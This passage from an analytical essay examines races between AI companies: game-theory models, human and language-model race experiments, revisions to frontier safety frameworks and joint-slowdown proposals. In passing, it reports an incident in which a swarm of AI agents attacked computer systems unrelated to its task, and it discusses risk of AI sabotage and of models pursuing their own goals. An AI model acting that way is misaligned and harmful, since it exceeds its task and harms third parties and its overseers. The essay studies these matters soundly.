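| 0.12 | 70% | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 86% | 5.0 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

In the first row, the firms race even though disaster is more likely than not within 14 years. They count only their own lost profits. According to the paper, firms that cared about losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example, with different numbers, in which a firm slightly ahead considers waiting for a rival that will keep racing anyway. Waiting is worth 0.3396 times the firm's current profit, and racing at once is worth 0.3448 times that profit. The firm races because waiting would give up its lead in exchange for a brief safe interval.

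Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing. Patience also favours it if the hazard rises with the gap, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers late in a race. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at nearly the maximum development speed.

A firm in this model can pause or resume development at any time, so speed does not ratchet. But capability never falls, and existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. At a hazard of 0.12, about five months of joint racing puts the two firms so far above the safety line that waiting for it to catch up would leave them worse off than continuing to race. After that, they race even under the pacing profile.

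### When firms can hide their progress

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than those they have released. In an extension of the race model, a rival sees a firm's new capability only after a lag, when the firm deploys it. Until then, the capability earns no profit and creates no risk. But a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

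Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest workable lag is about 2.4 years at a hazard of 0.12 but only about six months at 0.105, because a small head start is enough to undermine pacing when it is barely worthwhile.

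Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. The paper suggests letting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follow a company's research from the inside. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models monitoring between two governments that each choose whether to pause their AI programmes or secretly advance. Without monitoring, advancing is always better for each government. They can agree on a common level of monitoring, but neither will accept a level whose burden exceeds its gain from mutual restraint.

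### When stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a different race, in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and can never restart. Risk comes only from advancing the leading firm's technology, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. They then keep earning profits from what they have built.

Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from slightly better technology against the hazard of developing it. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, they develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its equally advanced rival was about to stop.

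The upper limit follows from working backwards. Suppose both firms reach it and one stops. The other sees that its rival's technology will never improve, and the hazard of going further alone now outweighs the gain, so it stops too. Since each firm knows that it can end the race by stopping, neither goes past the limit.

In one example, better technology increases both the size of the prize and a firm's share of it. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do, both limits are about 1.0, on a scale where technology advances by 1 per unit of time. With the stronger competition for shares used in the paper's charts, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5. Competition therefore pushes the technology further even with perfect information, but only up to a finite limit.

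Sharing the risk of disaster does not deter a firm that is sure its rival will deploy anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analysed a winner-takes-all race to deploy very powerful AI in which a disaster harms everyone. In a simplified version, the first firm to deploy wins V, and deployment by either firm brings an expected loss of D to both. A firm that is sure its rival will deploy gets V − D by going first and −D by waiting, so it gains V by going first, however large D is. Liability that falls only on the deploying firm reduces this gain, as does sharing the prize. Tan finds that either measure, if large enough, can stop firms from deploying at an expected loss.

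The risk of a shared disaster therefore leads a firm to hold back only if doing so can change what its rival does, which requires the rival to notice.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a player learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In their main example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a race lasts one unit on average before disaster. Racing forever is worth 1.18 per unit of current profit, stopping while the rival never finds out is worth 0.74, and both stopping at once is worth 10. Because both stopping is worth so much more, even a small chance that the rival finds out before disaster justifies stopping first. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 units.

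With shorter delays, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would like the other to stop first, so they may go past the upper limit while they wait. When news arrives quickly, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### Trust in the rival

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever be willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance, small or large, that a firm is "crazy", meaning that it never stops, whatever it sees. Two rational firms can then race to disaster because each suspects that the other is crazy.

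There are three zones of trust. With an average delay of 2 units in the same example, the boundaries work out as follows:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop immediately or all race forever. Stopping is worthwhile if a firm expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but not if it has to go first.
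- Above about 17%, stopping first can pay. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this is at most 24% when trust is 30%, and at most about 4% when trust is 50%.

These boundaries are low because the danger in this example is so great that a firm loses little by taking the chance that its rival will act sensibly. The order of the zones is more informative than the percentages.

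Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make matters worse. A firm that expects to hear quickly can keep racing until it has confirmation and lose little by waiting. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. At about 8% trust, stopping together is an equilibrium if the news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. At average delays between 0.56 and 2.3, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, the rival responds so fast that stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would support.

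### Applying the models to oversight

Human review slows development and also changes how dangerous a given capability is. The pacing model leaves out the second effect, because its safety line rises at the same rate whatever the companies do. Suppose cutting review raises both companies' development speed by 0.2 and adds to the hazard they share. By the same derivation as before, keeping review is jointly worthwhile if the cut would add at least 0.2(α − β) to the hazard, which is 0.04 a year when α − β = 0.2.

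A 4% yearly chance of destroying the whole industry is far more than most decisions about review could plausibly add. Smaller accidents can also give companies a reason for restraint if they hurt everyone. For example, an accident might lead to rules or lost customers that permanently reduce every company's profits by 10%. Cutting review would then have to cause 0.4 extra such accidents a year, or one every two and a half years, for restraint to be more profitable. If only the careless company suffers, it has a private reason to keep checking, and the shared-risk argument adds nothing.

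With those assumptions, the basic comparison between growth and shared risk also applies to oversight. So does the result that firms under identical conditions may either hold back or race, depending on what they expect of each other. Slow detection is probably a bigger problem for oversight than for capability, because a company eventually shows its capability when it releases a product but may never show how much checking its staff do.

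The upper cutoff in the pacing model is harder to apply to human oversight of AI. It assumes that the leader alone determines the hazard, so the leader can make everyone safer by slowing down. But a company that lags in capability can still cause a serious accident if nobody checks what its AI does, so a careful leader would remove only part of the danger.

Irreversibility also works differently in the two models than in a ratchet in oversight. In *Racing to Ruin*, the cautious act, stopping, is permanent, and the upper limit depends on this. If firms could resume after stopping, the threat of a renewed race could keep them below the limit, but it could also sustain races beyond it. A company that restores human review can usually cut it again, so a rival has less reason to treat the restoration as final.

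The pacing model produces a ratchet only with an added assumption, such as a one-off cost for a firm that returns to pacing after racing, like the cost of rebuilding a disbanded review team. With the earlier numbers and both firms still on the safety line, joint pacing is worth 5, and firms that have never raced can keep pacing at any hazard of at least 0.10. If returning costs 10% of that value, firms that have raced gain from going back only when the hazard reaches about 0.12. If it costs 25%, the hazard has to reach about 0.17. With the higher cost, the model shows hysteresis at hazards between 0.10 and 0.17, where firms can pace only if they have never raced.

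## What people and AI models do in repeated race experiments

The race models assume that teams either work out their best response or copy whoever earns more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han gave people the same choices. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

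The speeds and round payoffs came from *To regulate or not*, so unsafe play moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned 1.4 more, whatever the rival did. Whoever had gone further at the end also won a prize of 100, which tied players split. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. In the 60% condition, someone who won after playing unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

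### The registered hypotheses failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected less unsafe play at a 90% maximum risk than at 60%, and expected people's appetite for risk to predict how they played. But players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both conditions, and the gambles they picked in an earlier task did not predict their choices in the race.

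The researchers added the 10% condition later, and unsafe play was higher there, at 64%. The later timing and a different mix of players weaken this comparison. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% condition, against 23% in the 60% condition. The difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

The payoffs may help explain why people took the same chances at a 90% maximum risk as at 60%. Two players who are always safe can expect about 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 27 each at a 60% maximum and 7 at 90%. But a player who stays safe against an always-unsafe rival loses the prize and expects 5.4, so even at 90% it is slightly better to match the rival. If each player had to pick one action for the whole race, all-safe and all-unsafe play would both be equilibria at any maximum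 risk between about 52% and 92%, and which one a pair ended up in could depend on how the race began.

### Reaction to rivals more than inertia

All the positive findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after the registered hypotheses had failed. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. A positive coefficient in the table means unsafe play was more likely.

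| Predictor of unsafe play in this round | Simpler regression | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played unsafe last round | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Player's own unsafe play last round | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| Each step of lead over the rival | 0.07 | −0.30 |
| Player's own unsafe play in round one | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The rival's last move is the strongest predictor of unsafe play. An unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of unsafe play by 2.3 (a coefficient of 0.83), which would raise a 48% chance to about 68%. This looks like a noisy version of the matching response, in which players often, but far from always, followed a rival's cut in safety.

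The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, the effect in the study's title, is weaker. In the regression with interactions, the coefficient of −0.30 applies only when both players were safe in the previous round. In that case, being half a step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about 16%, an effect that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the player had been unsafe in the previous round, the estimate changes sign, and players in the lead were if anything slightly more likely to be unsafe again. This may only be because players get into the lead by playing unsafe.

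The second row of the table is the most relevant to a ratchet, because if cutting safety were habit-forming, a player's own unsafe choice should make another more likely. In these regressions it had no clear effect. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the coefficient for a player's own last move was −0.62 after rounds in which the rival was safe, so players who had just been unsafe tended to switch back. That analysis also gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, and the coefficient for the rival's last move then shrinks to 0.28 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

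People who chose unsafe play in the first round were more likely to choose it later. The regression coefficient is 0.29 before controlling for what happened in the previous round and about 0.22 afterwards, when it is only marginally significant. An aggressive start may lead a pair to play more aggressively later, but it is equally possible that some people are more aggressive throughout, which would affect both their first and later choices. All the predictors together explain little of the variation in what people chose.

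The experiment could not have shown a ratchet in safety, because players could return to safe development at any time without penalty. Doing so even lowered their setback risk. With the maximum risk set at 60%, a player who was unsafe for the first five rounds and then safe for four reduced their risk from 60% to 33%. But returning to safe development did not erase a lead. If one player is unsafe once and both then play safe, the half-step gap remains and decides who gets the whole prize, so the trailing player has a reason to cut safety even though the rival has stopped.

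Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with the three strategies from *To regulate or not* and a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When success strongly determines which strategies spread, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%. People did not behave this way. The model comes close to their behaviour only when success hardly affects which strategies spread and players often switch at random, so the fit does little to explain why people chose as they did. At 90%, conditional safety wins in the model. It stays half a step behind an unsafe rival and so never faces the setback, a protection that real companies could not count on.

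### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race with seven language models, most of them small and cheap: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people from the human experiment.

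The models differed widely in how often they played unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%, but its choices followed a different pattern. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, though it played unsafe far less often.

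Several models responded to the level of risk as the registered hypothesis predicted people would. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%. The two OpenAI models showed no such decline.

Pham and colleagues also grouped the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 trajectory fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some of this difference is expected when comparing hundreds of different people with repeated runs of one model. But a simulated industry in which every company runs on the same model would still leave out most of the variety in how people behave.

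Racing a model against a copy of itself also hides how it reacts when a rival undercuts it. Both copies of Claude Opus 5 were unsafe at low risk and safe at high risk, so its races give almost no evidence of what it would do if it were playing safe and its rival stopped. Pairing it with a different model or a scripted program would show this.

The versions with three to five players used only the two OpenAI models, in 180 races. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. With no added personality, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks.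 Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal again reflects which players get into the lead.

Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured risk preferences had almost no relation to how they played. If a company let a model decide how much checking to keep, a sentence in the prompt might therefore affect that decision more than anything a rival did.

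It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The stronger models probably do better, but they could have made their legal moves in every round without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues treat all their behavioural results as exploratory.

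### What a test of stickiness would need

To detect hysteresis, an experimenter has to change the conditions, change them back, and check whether behaviour also changes back. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, did this with groups of four who chose high or low effort over 60 rounds. Everyone's benefit depended on the lowest effort in the group, and each player paid for their own effort. In half of the 32 groups, the cost of effort rose gradually until high effort could never be worthwhile, then fell again. In the other half, the cost started high, fell below zero and rose again.

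At the same intermediate cost, groups achieved high effort 85% of the time if the cost had risen to that level and 13% if it had fallen to it. After the cost had continued to its extreme and returned to the intermediate level, the first groups were at 56% and the second at 69%. A temporary rise in cost therefore lowered high effort by 29 percentage points, and a temporary fall raised it by 56. Past costs clearly affected effort, but a ratchet requires effort to fall more easily than it rises, and here it did not. Brandts and Cooper, in *A Change Would Do You Good*, likewise found that once groups had learned to coordinate on higher effort, reducing the reward for it had little effect.

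Players in Romero's game could return to high effort at any time without paying an extra fee. They held back because they would pay for high effort and gain nothing from it if anyone else chose low effort. Expectations alone can therefore keep effort low, even when no staff have been lost and no money has been sunk. This should carry over to oversight only where a company wants to be careful as long as its rivals are. In the basic two-company game, where undercutting a careful rival brings an immediate gain, companies also need the threat of retaliation to stay careful.

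An experiment of this kind also needs a comparison group that never experiences the change. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), cooperation jumped when groups in a repeated game shrank from four players to two, but did not drop at first when they grew from two to four. Some of this apparent reverse ratchet, in which cooperation rises more easily than it falls, may just be optimism about starting fresh, because new groups of four also started out cooperative before cooperation collapsed.

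In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) tested the effect of irreversibility. Players in groups of three or five added to a shared stock that benefited everyone. In some sessions, each player could also withdraw up to an equal share of the stock, regardless of who had contributed, and in others nobody could withdraw anything. After about ten rounds, the median stock in groups of three was 16 when players could withdraw and 306 when they could not, compared with an ideal of 576. In theory, patient players could have sustained nearly the ideal stock by threatening withdrawals, but the players in the experiment did not. This is a reason not to assume that companies will reach the high levels of oversight that retaliation makes possible.

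As in the games of Lockwood and Thomas, irreversibility here locked in contributions rather than cuts. Its effect may also be unusually large, because the irreversible version stopped players from taking what others had paid in, and a company has no equivalent way to withdraw its rival's reviewers.

A direct test could keep the two-player race and randomly assign some pairs to face either a fee or a two-round wait, standing in for hiring and training, when they return to safe development after an unsafe round. The experimenter would raise the reward for speed for ten rounds and then lower it again, while control pairs played at the original reward throughout. If unsafe play then stayed higher than in the control pairs even among pairs with no fee or wait, expectations, habit or the gap in the race could explain this. If it stayed higher still among pairs with a fee or wait, the difference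 would measure how much that obstacle to restoring safety adds.

Some participants should play alone, to show how much of the effect depends on having a rival. Others should face a program that plays unsafe for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to safe play. This would separate reaction from inertia better than regressions on data from two people who influence each other. The race would also have to be longer. In the original game, a player finishing the fifth round could expect only four more, so refusing to pay for a return to safety might be a sensible response to the approaching end. The experimenter would also have to remove the final prize or reset the gap between the players when the pressure ended, because otherwise a player might stay unsafe just to catch up.

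## How AI companies have revised their safety commitments

In the race experiment, players saw each other's last move exactly. The closest equivalent for AI companies is their frontier safety frameworks, public documents that describe how they will test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and what precautions they will take. Each revision is dated and rivals can read it the same day, so a series of revisions looks much like the rounds of a repeated game.

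However, a company can strengthen its written commitments while people check less of its AI's work. Safety frameworks mostly cover model theft, misuse for weapons and sabotage by AI, and contain little about how often a person checks what an AI does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets a goal of "eyes on everything" inside the company, which means logging all critical AI development work and using AI to analyse the logs. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met another goal in October 2026 by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and comparing it with people who search for them for rewards. Both measures may improve safety, but neither raises the oversight level h, which counts only checks by people.

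### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed. Rivals therefore responded at first by strengthening their own commitments, although writing a framework is far easier than carrying it out.

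By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy eight times, and the last four revisions came within five months of version 3.0. This table sorts the main changes by direction and draws largely on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
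| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; strongest security standard becomes a recommendation | Risk Reports, a Roadmap and some external review |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can demand external review and must approve the reviewers |
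| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Companies loosened some commitments because of experience rather than competition. Anthropic, for example, found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

Changes to the thresholds are harder to interpret. The older policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model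 would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic thus raised the threshold as its models were getting close to it, although it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that the old threshold did not require.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It also moved the most demanding security standard, which aims to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in operation, including automated filters that block help with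 chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic added three things:

- It publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.
- Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals that are explicitly not binding. Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.
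- External reviewers comment publicly on Risk Reports. This is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If the company's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

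The main reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite is the collective action problem in the race models. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do rather than responding to a cut one had already made.

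In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for a single company to implement, since the research organisation RAND describes the highest of its own security levels as "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have the same problems, so competition explains only part of the change.

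### Clauses that depend on rivals

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy already had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that in version 1.0 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. This is close to a matching response, though Anthropic also promised to press the US government to act in that case.

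OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 similarly allows the company to reduce its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition means that OpenAI would follow a rival only part of the way down. This limits the damage once a rival has cut its safeguards, but also gives the rival less reason not to cut them. In the two-company game, suppose each company permanently follows a fraction f of any cut the other makes. A company that cuts its oversight by a small amount ε saves about hε in every round, starting now, and loses fε in every round after this one. The cut does not pay as long as

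h ≤ fδ.

At δ = 0.8, the highest self-enforcing level is 0.8 if rivals match cuts fully, but only 0.4 if they follow halfway.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind might use this condition to justify skipping a burdensome measure that nobody else takes, though it might lose that justification once others take it.

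Anthropic's current appendix on competitors is the clearest case of matching upwards. It covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
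| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The second promise lapses if even one relevant competitor fails to provide strong evidence of its safety. If there are five competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five do is about a third.

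The third promise needs only one careful competitor, but it also has a condition about cost. If companies used such a clause for human review, it would no longer apply to a company that had disbanded its reviewers, because matching a competitor that had kept its team would cost the company more than the competitor had spent.

Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 also changed the level of safeguards Anthropic starts from. Under the older policy, Anthropic began with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if other companies did not keep up. Now it begins with a lower level and promises to raise it if others raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Two companies with the old kind of clause could both keep their safeguards high indefinitely, but with only the new promise to match, both could keep them low indefinitely while each waited for the other.

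These promises became less hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. If a highly capable model is imminent, whether Anthropic has to delay depends on what it knows about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards, and it probably knows little about them.

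Companies can also adopt a rival's stronger safety practices without a clause in their policies that provides for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show that they fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic races to build better AI so that it can lead on safety, and that this draws its rivals into racing on AI development as well as on safety.

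### A ratchet or a more honest policy

The policy has arguably ratcheted down. The escape clause became broader in 2024, the pause commitment disappeared in 2026, and no later version has restored it. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent. They also report that some people trust Anthropic less because it had let them believe the old commitment was binding. This loss of trust could make the decline harder to reverse, since rivals would have less reason to rely on a new promise to pause.

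Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view version 3.0 more positively than they had at first. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. If it had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to play down the risk its own models added. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a commitment it would not follow. On this reading, Anthropic lowered its stated commitments to match its real intentions, and its behaviour need not have changed.

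The new transparency still relies mostly on Anthropic's own reporting, as Williams and Freund note, but outsiders have begun to test it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information. Anthropic would have had little reason to invite this kind of disagreement if it only wanted cover for weaker commitments.

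The revisions alone cannot show which reading is right, because the pressure from rivals has not yet eased. Anthropic has shown that it can be more cautious than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Version 3.1 had already clarified that the company remained free to take such steps. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time, and pausing releases need not slow training or internal use.

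Many critics are unconvinced by Anthropic's overall approach. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, describe a statement criticising the company's risk-taking that appeared the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement.

### Attempts to slow down together

If no company will slow down alone, several could slow down together. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, had called for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI together. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

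Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies had to slow down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of agents in an incident involving OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
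2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step addresses the problem of hidden progress in the pacing model. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure its rivals, but Anthropic learns nothing about them until they let evaluators in too.

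Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to the call, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also backed it. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders' public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

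The suit reflects a real difficulty, because a joint slowdown relies on the same incentives as the cartels that Green and Porter modelled. Customers get less of a product than competition would give them, whether the companies are protecting the public or their profits. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought that safety work could go ahead without one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

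On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start". Such an accord may help companies expect caution from each other, but it adds no penalty for a company that cuts corners on safety.

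By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His proposals include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. A law could raise standards for every company it covers at once, so none would have to go first and hope that others followed.

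David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is plausible. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not consider a leaked draft bill from the company clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November proposal is less open to this objection because it would leave states free to go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company in the lead may benefit from a slower race and still be right that nobody will slow down alone. The charge of capture is therefore a better argument against letting companies write the rules than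 against having rules.

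## Lost skills and reviewers as a barrier to restoring oversight

A law requiring companies to restore human review would work only if they still had people who could do it. Unlike the players in the race experiment, a company that has gone a year without reviewers can't simply resume review, because it has lost some of the people and skills it needs.

Besides losing reviewers and their skills, companies may hire fewer juniors if AI does the simple work that juniors used to learn from. There would then be fewer people to replace senior reviewers when they retire. As AI produces more work, the same number of reviewers can also check only a smaller share of it.

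How much these losses matter depends on how long the cut lasts. In the earlier example of hysteresis, review with a trained team was worth 2 a year more than it cost, but rebuilding a disbanded team added 4 a year to the cost. Suppose that extra cost builds up gradually as people leave and forget, following 4(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where t is the time since the cut and τ measures how slowly capacity fades. The company resumes review if the extra cost is still below 2 when the pressure ends, so the pressure must end within 0.69τ of the cut. If τ is a year, that is about eight months. The temporary punishments that can sustain cooperation between rivals would also have to end within that time, or they would become permanent.

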